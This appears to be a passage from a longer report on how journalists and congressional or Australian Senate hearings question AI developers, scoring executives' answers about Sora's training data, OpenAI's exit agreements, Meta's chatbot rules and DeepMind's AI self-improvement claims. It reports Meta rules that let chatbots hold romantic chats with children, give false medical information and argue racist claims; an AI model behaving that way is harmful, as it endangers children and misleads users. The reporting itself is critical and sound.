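Murati confirmed off camera that Sora was trained on Shutterstock material, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI's CTO Won't Discuss Training Data for AI Video Generator Sora*. Stern already knew that OpenAI had a deal with Shutterstock, but she learned from this answer that Sora had used the material. Someone outside OpenAI could check the answer, because Shutterstock has its own record of what it licensed.

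Murati was more forthcoming on other subjects. She told Stern that Sora was still "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*. She also indicated that OpenAI planned to release Sora that year, which it did in December.

Stern's questions were well designed. She began with a broad question and then asked about particular websites, which required only a yes or no. She might have done even better by first quoting OpenAI's stock phrase, as the BBC interviewer did with Thatcher, and then asking which websites it covered.

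### What has become known since

Three weeks after the interview, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that training Sora on YouTube videos would be a "clear violation" of the site's terms. But he did not know whether OpenAI had done so, according to *OpenAI could be in a 'clear violation' of YouTube's terms of service* (Confino, 2024).

Days later the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. According to Gizmodo, the *Times* also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had personally helped to collect the videos. Engadget's *OpenAI and Google reportedly used transcriptions of YouTube videos* explains that OpenAI used the transcripts to train GPT-4, a language model, so the report does not answer Stern's question about Sora. It makes it more plausible that OpenAI also used YouTube for Sora, but it does not contradict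 anything Murati said.

In May 2024 a Bloomberg journalist asked Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, to "clear up once and for all" whether the company had trained Sora on YouTube data. 9to5Google (2024) reported that Lightcap agreed the conversation about data was important and said that "we obviously need to know" where data comes from. He then turned to the need for a system to show creators where AI companies use their work, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Again Refuses to Say if It Used Your Content* (2024). His response scores zero, and because it stays on the subject of data throughout, it resembles the dodge that Rogers and Norton's viewers missed.

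The *Washington Post* tried another approach in September 2025 and tested Sora itself. According to Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*, in dozens of attempts its reporters got clips that closely resembled the Netflix show *Wednesday* and the game *Minecraft*, along with the logos of TikTok and Twitch. This is good evidence that Sora was trained on such material, but it cannot show where OpenAI got the copies, since trailers and game recordings circulate on many websites. The *Post* claimed only "some clues" in its headline, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI won't say whose content trained its video tool*.

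Several YouTube creators sued OpenAI on 3 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment v OpenAI Inc*. Their *Class Action Complaint* alleges "on information and belief" that their videos helped train Sora. Lawyers use that phrase for something a client believes but cannot yet prove. OpenAI had already discontinued Sora by then, and Tubefilter (2026) observed that the question had never received a concrete answer in court. Two years after Stern asked, her readers could be confident about Shutterstock but had only indirect evidence about YouTube.

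### Fair reasons for not answering

Murati may really not have known. A chief technology officer oversees many teams and might not know every source they used. PetaPixel suspected that she knew and didn't want to say, but nobody could tell from the interview alone. A questioner can learn more by asking who at the company knows, and by what date that person will reply. Someone who is evading then has to find another excuse, because a person who is honestly unsure can usually name a colleague. Not knowing is also only a temporary reason for not answering, since Lightcap could have asked a colleague in the two months after Stern's interview.

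Lawsuits are a stronger reason for silence. The *New York Times* and the Authors Guild were already suing OpenAI when Murati spoke, and a careless sentence on camera could have become evidence. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the central issue in those cases, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, was still before a judge in November 2026. But Murati did not give litigation as her reason, and nobody can test a reason that a company hasn't stated. A reporter can ask whether the lawsuits prevent an answer, and whether the company has already given that answer to a court.

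A company may disclose what it did even while it is being sued. Suno, which makes an AI music generator, admitted in a court filing in October 2026 that it had taken training audio from YouTube, and it named the software it had used. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) notes that Suno had admitted this before, but the statement was still specific and checkable. Suno argues that what it did was lawful, which shows that a developer can describe a practice while defending it.

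When a company cites trade secrets as a reason not to answer, a questioner can ask for less. A full list of sources, with the amount taken from each, might help a competitor build a similar model. It is harder to see what a competitor would learn from a yes or no about one very large website. The questioner could, for example, ask only what share of the videos OpenAI had licensed. If the company refuses even that, protecting trade secrets is probably not its only reason.

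Security can justify withholding details for longer, because a description of how to get past a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to do so. The developer can usually still say whether it has found a weakness in the safeguards, when it fixed the problem and whether an outsider has checked the fix. Security is a poor reason for refusing to say whether a video model was trained on YouTube videos.

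Many people will take a refusal to answer as a yes. That can be unfair, because if a company denied every false allegation and stayed silent on the true ones, its silence would soon reveal which were true. A company with anything to protect therefore has a reason to refuse every question of a certain kind, including those it could answer harmlessly. This is defensible if the company does it consistently. OpenAI, however, confirmed using material from Shutterstock, with which it had a deal, but did not confirm using material from YouTube, whose terms forbid unauthorised downloading. That makes it more likely that the true answer about YouTube was awkward, though the lawsuits could also explain the difference.

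## What have journalists got out of AI developers?

When Joanna Stern asked Mira Murati about Sora's training data, she had no document that could show whether Murati's answer was complete. In an interview the company has agreed to, a reporter learns what the executive is willing to say. Reporters with documents or inside sources are in a much stronger position, because they can find something out first and then ask the company to respond.

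### How reporters get their answers

An agreed interview starts with a request to the company's press office, or an offer from it, often around a product launch. The two sides settle its length and terms. "On the record" means the outlet can publish the executive's words and name. "On background" usually means it can publish the words without the name, and "off the record" that it can publish neither. A press officer often sits in. The executive can decline any question or leave. A reporter who gets a vague answer can ask again but usually can't prove that there is more to tell.

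Reporting from leaked documents begins when a current or former employee gives a reporter a contract, messages or internal rules. The reporter checks that they are genuine, perhaps by comparing signatures and dates or by finding a second person who has seen them, and tries not to expose the source. Reporters then tell the company what they plan to publish and give it a deadline to reply.

Asking for a reply is fair to the company and catches mistakes. It also puts pressure on the company, which doesn't know what else the reporter has. If the company denies something true, the reporter may publish the proof in the next article.

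### Four interviews

Four interviews from 2025 and 2026 show how much the answers vary. They are prominent examples, not a representative sample. The table paraphrases the questions and shows how each answer did on the same five checks applied to Murati's.

| Interviewer and guest | Question | Answer | Responsive | Specific | New | Checkable | Settled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
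| Brad Gerstner and Sam Altman, podcast, autumn 2025 | How can OpenAI commit to spending $1.4 trillion on revenue of $13 billion? | Revenue was "well more" than that | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Anderson Cooper and Dario Amodei, television, November 2025 | Who elected you and Sam Altman? | "No one" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei, podcast, February 2026 | How much do AI coding tools really speed up the work? | Perhaps 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months before | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
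| Stephen Morris and Koray Kavukcuoglu, newspaper, November 2026 | What explains Google DeepMind's recent gains? | AI that helps to improve itself | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| The same | How many people use the new models? | He declined to say | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

Gerstner is an investor whose firm owns shares in OpenAI, so he was hardly a hostile questioner. Altman was still irritated enough to offer to find a buyer for the shares. The following week Altman posted online that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year. That disclosure would score four, although a strict scorer might deduct the point for novelty because newspapers had already reported similar forecasts from unnamed sources.

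A running rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Press reports later put OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at about $13 billion, the figure Gerstner had used, so Altman's "well more" was fair only if he meant the running rate. Gerstner could have found out by asking what period Altman was describing.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Cooper a candid answer that told viewers nothing they didn't know. The answer still scores four because a plain statement of a familiar fact does well on every check except novelty, which is a weakness in the test. The exchange had some value as an admission, since Amodei also said he was uncomfortable with a few companies making such large decisions, but it didn't reveal what Anthropic had decided.

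Patel's question was harder to dismiss because he cited an experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. Amodei could no longer rely on his staff's impressions, and gave an estimate that an outsider with access to Anthropic's records could test.

### Self-improvement at Google DeepMind

Kavukcuoglu became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and spoke to the *Financial Times* that November. He credited self-improvement for the lab's leap in capability and its faster releases, and added that Google would never give up human oversight entirely, according to Morris (2026) in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Arabic edition; roughly, "DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves"). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports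 that he called self-improvement a "major factor" and explains that the term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month earlier, is hard to reconcile with this. Its first finding on the subject was that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The second was that AI had begun to automate some parts of the research but that humans remained involved. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the summary sheet for Argon, the model the report covers, also listed the company's danger thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

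Both statements could be true. Google released three more models between the Argon report and the interview, and the effect may have grown. AI might also speed up several steps of the research without speeding up the research as a whole, if people still have to wait for something else. Kavukcuoglu gave Morris another explanation, that the lab had made the right bets six or seven months before and they had gradually produced results.

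The company also had different reasons to be careful in the two settings. In a safety report, a finding that AI was greatly accelerating research would suggest that the company was approaching a threshold at which it should add safeguards. In a newspaper, the same claim makes the company look like it is winning. Morris reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day that October, after investors balked at its spending plans. These incentives don't show that either statement was insincere, but they are a good reason to ask for a number.

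The obvious question was what had changed since October, and by what measure. Morris's article doesn't show whether he asked it. Newspaper interviews rarely print the questions, so readers can't tell whether the reporter forgot to ask something or the executive dodged it and the editor cut the exchange. A recorded podcast is better in this respect, even when the host is gentler.

Companies can give more precise answers than "a major factor". METR, an independent group that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's research in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This is well above the figure Amodei gave Patel, but the two estimates measure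 different things and the tools had improved in between, so we still don't know whether his answer was right.

Outsiders can also test a related claim without the company's help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had just published. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. This doesn't contradict Kavukcuoglu, since AI can help researchers a great deal without being able to replace them, but it suggests that a reporter should ask which of the two is meant.

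### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, which reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

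Altman posted a reply the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even from people who refused to sign. He accepted that earlier exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

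That answer was specific, and Piper could check it because former employees gave her more documents. Her second report appeared on 22 May. One of the documents, dated 10 April 2023, was an incorporation document for the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and Business Insider noted that Altman had signed it. Such documents gave OpenAI very broad power to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it.

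Piper also had a letter, signed by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested equity. In a message to staff that also leaked, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, according to extracts from Piper's article that the blogger Hasnain reproduces. In two cases Piper reviewed, the exit papers gave people only seven days to sign.

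The signature proves that Altman had the chance to read the provision a year earlier, but not that he knew about it, since chief executives sign many papers drafted by lawyers. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported one side of a lawsuit.

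OpenAI changed the policy within a week of the first article. It told Piper it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement, to say that it "has not and will not cancel their vested equity" and to release them from the promise not to criticise it. Bloomberg confirmed the change. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had not said it would contact every former employee, and that anyone it left out would still be unable to complain.

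The change also matters to other journalists, because such agreements stop former employees from talking to them. The following month a group of current and former staff went to the *New York Times*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes their complaint that OpenAI was putting profit and growth first, and the view of one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, that the company was "recklessly racing". Outsiders can't easily check those judgements. Even insiders who can speak freely may have no document to show, or may not want to break a promise of confidentiality by showing it.

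### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It was more than 200 pages long and set rules for the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Horwitz told Tech Policy Press that Meta had written it to show its staff, and the contractors who help train the models, which chatbot behaviour was acceptable.

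Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations, produce false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The rules did set limits. For example, chatbots could write false statements about real people only if they made clear that these were untrue. Meta wrote in the document that the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable replies. Because the standards describe the most Meta would tolerate, they do not show how often its chatbots went that far.

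According to the document itself, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. An interview would probably not have revealed this. The approvals ruled out the explanation that a junior employee or outside contractor had made a mistake that nobody senior saw.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month, and called them errors inconsistent with its policies. So the rules existed, and Meta changed them only after a reporter asked. Meta's confirmation scores all five points on the answer test because the document supports it.

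Later that month Meta said it would also train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm, as The Decoder (2025) reported. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version. Reuters can take much of the credit for the first changes. By January Meta was also facing lawsuits and pressure from politicians, including a letter from Senator Josh Hawley (2025), *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, sent the day after the Reuters report appeared.

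Meta told Reuters that it had not revised some of the other passages, and it declined to supply the updated document. The public therefore knew the old rules in detail but had to rely on Meta's own account of the new ones. A leak shows what a company was doing on one date, and outsiders cannot see whether the company has since stopped unless the source risks leaking again.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping such rules private. People who want to misuse a chatbot could look up where the limits are, and staff who expect their drafts to appear in a newspaper may stop writing down difficult cases. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because documents like it are among the best descriptions of how these systems should behave.

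### A warning that OpenAI did not pass on

The closest comparison from 2026 is the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on a mass shooting that February in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The *Journal* learned that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. Managers decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

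OpenAI confirmed the ban. It said it refers users to the police when there is a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not met that threshold. It had contacted the police after the shooting. Its reason for a high threshold is worth considering, since most people who type something violent into a chatbot will never hurt anyone, and a police visit can also do harm. After Canadian ministers summoned its representatives, OpenAI said it would loosen its criteria for referrals.

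An interviewer could have asked Altman at any time in 2025 how OpenAI decides when to call the police, and he would probably have given a general statement about balancing safety and privacy. The *Journal* could ask yes-or-no questions about a particular account, a particular month and a decision that named people had made. But it learned these details only after the shooting. Reporting that relies on insiders tends to come late, because people are more willing to take risks for a reporter once something has gone wrong.

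### Promises as evidence

A reporter without a leak can sometimes check a company's conduct against its own promises. In July 2023 Google and other developers pledged at the White House to publish safety reports on their most powerful new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without one. A Google product manager told the news site TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release, according to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information*, compiled by PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt AI development. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that Google had broken its commitment by not publishing a safety report.

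Google published a report about a week later. An expert in AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Press attention may have hurried Google, or the company may have been about to publish anyway. The reporters needed no inside access to establish the main fact, because anyone could read what Google had promised and see that the report was missing.

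### What access costs

Critics use the term "access journalism" for reporting that depends on powerful people agreeing to talk. They worry that reporters will ask easier questions to get another interview. This pressure has probably increased, because an executive who dislikes a newspaper's questions can now give a long interview to a friendly podcast host or write a blog post instead.

Some outlets also need well-known executives to speak at their conferences. The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* was a conversation between Kavukcuoglu and the publication's founder at its own event in San Francisco. An outlet that embarrasses its guests on stage may have trouble finding speakers. But The Information has also published a good deal that developers did not want known, so needing speakers does not determine how an outlet will behave.

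It is hard to show that access has softened any particular interview, because the evidence would be a question the journalist didn't ask. Journalists who do such interviews can fairly answer the general charge by pointing out that an executive who speaks on the record leaves a statement that somebody can later test. Altman's denial about the exit agreements became informative when Piper found the signature. Kavukcuoglu's remark is useful mainly because it conflicts with his company's report. Reporters also point out that regular contact with a company introduces them to people who later bring them documents.

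This defence works only if somebody goes back to check. If an outlet publishes "a major factor" and moves on to covering the next model, the company just gets free publicity. Editors could reduce the problem by assigning the follow-up to a reporter who does not need the executive's goodwill, and by publishing the full transcript, including any refusals to answer.

### Publishers with a stake in the answer

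Many news organisations now do business with the companies they cover. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI in May 2024. Vox Media announced a deal with OpenAI a week after Piper's second report. Reuters licensed its news to Meta the year before it published Meta's chatbot rules. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI while licensing its work to Amazon.

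Journalists usually reply that the newsroom and the business side work separately. Vox, for example, adds a note to articles about OpenAI that mentions their partnership and says its reporting remains "editorially independent". Some reporting supports this claim. Reuters and the *Journal* both investigated companies that were paying their owners, and obtained some of the most damaging information anyone has got from those companies. But these investigations don't show how many stories editors dropped or never assigned, and a smaller publisher that relied on such a deal to stay in business might be less willing to investigate its partner.

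A lawsuit creates a conflict of interest in the other direction. When the *Times* reported on OpenAI's use of YouTube videos, it was already suing the company for using its own work without permission. The report could be accurate, but the *Times* had an interest in the subject that its readers might not share. Developers can fairly ask outlets to disclose such lawsuits, and the *Times* does. A conflict of interest matters less when the outlet publishes the document it is reporting on, because readers can judge it for themselves. It matters most in an interview or a commentary, which depends heavily on the questions the outlet chose.

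### Friendly experts and hostile generalists

A questioner who knows little about AI may not notice a weak answer. "End-to-end acceleration" and "self-improvement" sound like the same thing, and only someone who had read the Argon report would be likely to see a conflict. Patel knew the research on programmers' productivity well enough to rule out the easy reply, and Amodei gave him a number.

Tucker Carlson, a far more hostile interviewer with no technical background, spoke to Altman in September 2025. When they discussed suicide, Altman estimated aloud that about 15,000 people a week kill themselves worldwide and that a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, so perhaps 1,500 of those who died each week had been talking to it. He was working from general statistics rather than disclosing company data, and an expert might have asked what OpenAI's own records showed. The next month OpenAI published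 a measurement. In a given week, about 0.15% of users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

These cases favour the friendly expert, but they are weak evidence for a general rule. Patel had more than two hours, while a television segment lasts a few minutes after editing. Amodei may be more forthcoming than Altman. Executives also choose which invitations to accept, and may save their better answers for people they expect to treat them well. A fair comparison would have different interviewers question the same executive on the same subject in the same month.

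Expertise also has a drawback. Interviewers who share the industry's interests tend to ask when AI will surpass human researchers, and get a forecast in reply. They may be less likely to ask what happens to a complaint about a chatbot that upset a child. Stern, who reviews consumer technology for a general audience, asked Murati a very simple question about YouTube, which proved harder to answer than many technical ones.

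Reporters who knew the company well got the best results. Piper had covered AI safety for years, and former OpenAI staff trusted her with papers they risked millions of dollars by sharing. Horwitz had long reported on Meta from its internal documents. In a later investigation, Horwitz used such documents to show that Meta had projected that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive, a more informative reply than most executives give in an interview. Neither reporter needed to understand how a language model works to read a contract or a rulebook.

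## What have legislative hearings put on the record?

Reporters depend on executives who agree to talk or on other people who leak information. Committees of the US Congress can compel testimony but have rarely forced AI developers to give it, so developers have volunteered most of what they have told Congress in person.

### How a hearing works

The chair of a committee or subcommittee, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and what it will be about. Other members can suggest witnesses, but the chair makes the final decision, as Ban, Park and You explain in *How Are Politicians Informed*. Since 1970 the minority has been able to call its own witnesses on at least one day.

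On 4 June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Jensen Huang to invite him to a hearing. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use to train their models. Warren wrote that he would have five minutes to speak and should expect questions from any senators who attended (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

At a hearing, the chair and the ranking member make opening statements, the witnesses summarise their written testimony, and members question them in turn. Each member typically gets five minutes for both questions and answers. A long answer can use up most of that time, and the next member often changes the subject. A senator who wanted to ask about one website after another, as Joanna Stern did with Mira Murati, would have to do it quickly or persuade a colleague to continue.

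Some committees, including Senate Judiciary, normally swear in their witnesses, but others often don't. Lying is hard to prosecute either way, because prosecutors have to prove that the witness knew the statement was false and that it mattered to the inquiry. Witnesses with good lawyers therefore often qualify their answers with phrases like "I believe" and "as far as I recall".

In Australia, the Senate sets up a committee of members from several parties to inquire into a subject over several months and write a report. The chair shares out the time without a fixed five-minute rule, and a witness who lacks a figure can take the question "on notice" and reply in writing. Under a 1987 law, the Senate can itself punish someone who misleads a committee with up to six months in prison, whereas Congress normally has to persuade the Justice Department to prosecute. In practice the Senate hardly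 ever punishes anyone. A parliament also can't do much about a foreign executive who stays abroad. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before British MPs.

### Why members make speeches

Many of the questions at hearings are speeches. To measure this for *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, the political scientist Ju Yeon Park collected transcripts of 12,820 hearings in the House of Representatives from 1997 to 2016, which contained about a million statements by members. Online workers who had passed a test compared 3,000 paragraphs in pairs and chose the one that sounded more like grandstanding. Software trained on their choices then scored every statement for grandstanding from 0 to 100.

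A statement counted as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass or attack the witness. Factual descriptions and questions that sought information were at the other end of the scale. When Park tested the software on 300 paragraphs left out of its training, its scores correlated at 0.70 with the workers' scores. That is accurate enough to compare groups of members, but the software could still misjudge many individual statements.

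Park found that the same member grandstands more in the minority than in the majority. The difference was 0.6 points when different parties held the House and the presidency, and 1.3 points when one party held both. These effects are modest, since a member's score typically varied by about 4.3 points from one Congress to another. Chairs' statements scored more than four points lower than those of ordinary members. Park argues that members who can't pass laws try to please their voters with speeches instead.

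Members may be right to think grandstanding works. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) quotes Park's later finding that when members grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress, "their vote share tends to increase". Hardly any voters watch hearings, but members can post clips. LSE's *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (2024) summarises a different study, which suggests that grandstanding will continue unless Congress and the media change and hearings concentrate on specific proposals.

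The score measures tone, however, and a hostile question can still be useful. Park's definition would count a question meant to embarrass a witness as grandstanding even if it produced a confession. The study compares statements with one another, so it can't show what share of hearing time goes to speeches. It stops in 2016, before Congress took much interest in AI.

### Which witnesses bring information

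A committee's choice of witnesses matters as much as its members' conduct. Ban, Park and You compiled data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. A quarter of the witnesses were government officials. About 9% came from individual companies and 6% from trade associations. Researchers at universities and think tanks made up a little over 8%, and private citizens under 3%.

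For part of that period the three also measured how much "analytical" information each kind of witness gave, meaning statements about a policy that could turn out to be false. This is close to the fourth check in the answer test. They could not check a million statements by hand, so they counted words associated with reasoning and evidence. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious representatives the lowest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use roughly 32 more of these words than a private citizen.

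Counting words is a rough method, better at showing what kind of language a committee will hear than whether the committee will learn anything. An executive who says "data" and "research" in every sentence would score well, while a mother who gives the exact date and wording of a chatbot's message might score badly.

The study also found that committees invite more researchers when they are exploring a subject than when they already have a bill to promote, and that they depend on their own staff to find them. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technology. The committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts then invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses.

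Some members of Congress admit they lack expertise. Axios quotes Josh Brecheen, who chairs a House oversight subcommittee, describing a hearing on emerging technology as an exercise for "so many of us that are not experts". But ignorance is less of a problem than it was when a senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how a free service made money. After a Senate hearing on AI in July 2023, The Information found the members surprisingly well informed, and cited Richard Blumenthal's question about putting safety brakes on AutoGPT, an early AI agent.

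### Five answers on the record

The table applies the five checks to answers from four hearings in Congress and one in Australia. These exchanges are well known, so they probably make hearings look more productive than they usually are.

| Witness and hearing | Question | Answer | Responsive | Specific | New | Checkable | Settled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, US Senate, May 2023 | Do you make a lot of money? | He was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
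| Melinda Claybaugh of Meta, Australian Senate, September 2024 | Has Meta taken every public post since 2007, unless the user made it private? | "Correct" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Sam Altman, US Senate, May 2025 | Should a government institute set standards for AI? | "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| David Feith, former White House official, US Senate, June 2026 | Would you support bailing out AI companies? | "Hard to generalize" | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
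| Jensen Huang of Nvidia, US Senate, December 2026 | Are your chips being smuggled into China? | "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |

The question of Altman's pay came up almost by accident. Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write for AI, and Altman suggested a new agency to license the most powerful models. Kennedy asked whether Altman might run it, Altman said he loved his current job, and Kennedy asked if he made a lot of money. Altman answered under oath that he had no stake in the company, which the news site Semafor had reported two months earlier.

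Altman's testimony about his stake in OpenAI was also incomplete. OpenAI soon said on its website that he did not hold equity "directly" but had an indirect interest through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead. In December 2024 Altman told an interviewer that he had once held a little more through another investment firm's fund. He also legally owned OpenAI's start-up fund until 2024, although OpenAI said he had no financial interest in it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, complained that he had not told the board he owned it.

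All of this looks small compared with the company's value, and a person can own part of a fund without thinking that they own what it holds, so it would be hard to call the answer a wilful lie. Kennedy could have covered indirect holdings by asking whether Altman had any interest "directly or through a fund". He might have learned more by asking about Altman's stakes in other companies that did business with OpenAI, which the *Wall Street Journal* investigated a year later.

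The Australian exchange went better because a second senator did not accept the first answer. Tony Sheldon, who chaired the inquiry into AI, asked Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, whether the company had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its models. She replied, "We have not done that." David Shoebridge of the Greens then said that Meta had taken every photo and text posted on Facebook and Instagram since 2007 unless the user had made it private, and she agreed.

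Shoebridge's question was long and accusing, and Park's online workers would probably have marked it as grandstanding. It worked because it described the practice precisely, including the one exception, so Claybaugh could only agree or deny it. Meta had said the year before that it trained on public posts, so the new information was how far back those posts went. Claybaugh also confirmed that Australians could not opt out as Europeans could, and that photos of children on a parent's public account could be included. Her first answer was short, specific and checkable, so on its own it would have done well on the answer test, but it was wrong and might have stood if the questioning had ended with Sheldon.

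Even this committee felt it had learned too little. When it reported that November, Sheldon compared listening to Amazon, Meta and Google to "sitting through a cheap magic trick".

### Anthropic's ties to Google

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023. Anthropic presents itself as a company founded to make AI safe, so senators had good reason to ask how much influence Google had over it as an investor. The Information titled its report on the testimony "Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship".

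A useful answer would have included the size of Google's stake and whether it came with votes or board seats. That February, the *Financial Times* had reported that Google paid about $300 million for roughly 10%. In March 2025, the *New York Times* obtained court filings showing that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seats. The filings supported the idea that Google did not control Anthropic, and Anthropic might have welcomed having this on the record two years earlier.

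A private company's contracts with its investors often restrict what it can say about them, so Amodei may not have been free to give every detail. But a witness in that position can tell the committee about the restriction and offer the figures in confidence.

### A friendly hearing

In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, this time for a Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", with executives from Microsoft and two other technology companies. Ted Cruz, the chair, opened by attacking European regulation and promising a bill to spare AI companies from some rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, said she was proud to have Altman and Microsoft's president there, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Altman set aside his prepared remarks to tell the senators about learning to program in an attic in St Louis.

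Altman volunteered one figure, that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but most of the rest of his testimony was opinion. He said that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous", and he gave a mixed answer about the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the US government.

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models. At the hearing two years later, he opposed something very similar. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been telling each set of senators what they wanted to hear. A senator with the earlier transcript could have read his proposal back to him and asked what had changed.

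Friendly hearings are useful to legislators, who need to know what a law would cost and whether companies could comply. But legislators can easily get the companies' view of regulation from their lobbyists. A committee with four executives in the room could ask for information that lobbyists are less likely to offer, such as how often a safety test has delayed a release.

### Two empty chairs in 2026

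Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declined Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to the Banking Committee's hearing on 11 June 2026 and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. Warren had wanted him to repeat under oath his claim that there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia's chips to China. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Nvidia CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, she complained that he later found time for a private dinner with Republican senators.

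The hearing went ahead with policy experts, including Feith, who had served on the National Security Council, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Warren asked all four witnesses to say in one sentence, or even one word, whether the government should bail out AI companies. Two said no, Feith talked about an existing fund for chip factories, and the fourth said he had not seen a proposal, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). The question was admirably short, but it asked for opinions from people who did not run AI companies, and none of them could have told Warren how much a particular developer had borrowed and when it had to repay it.

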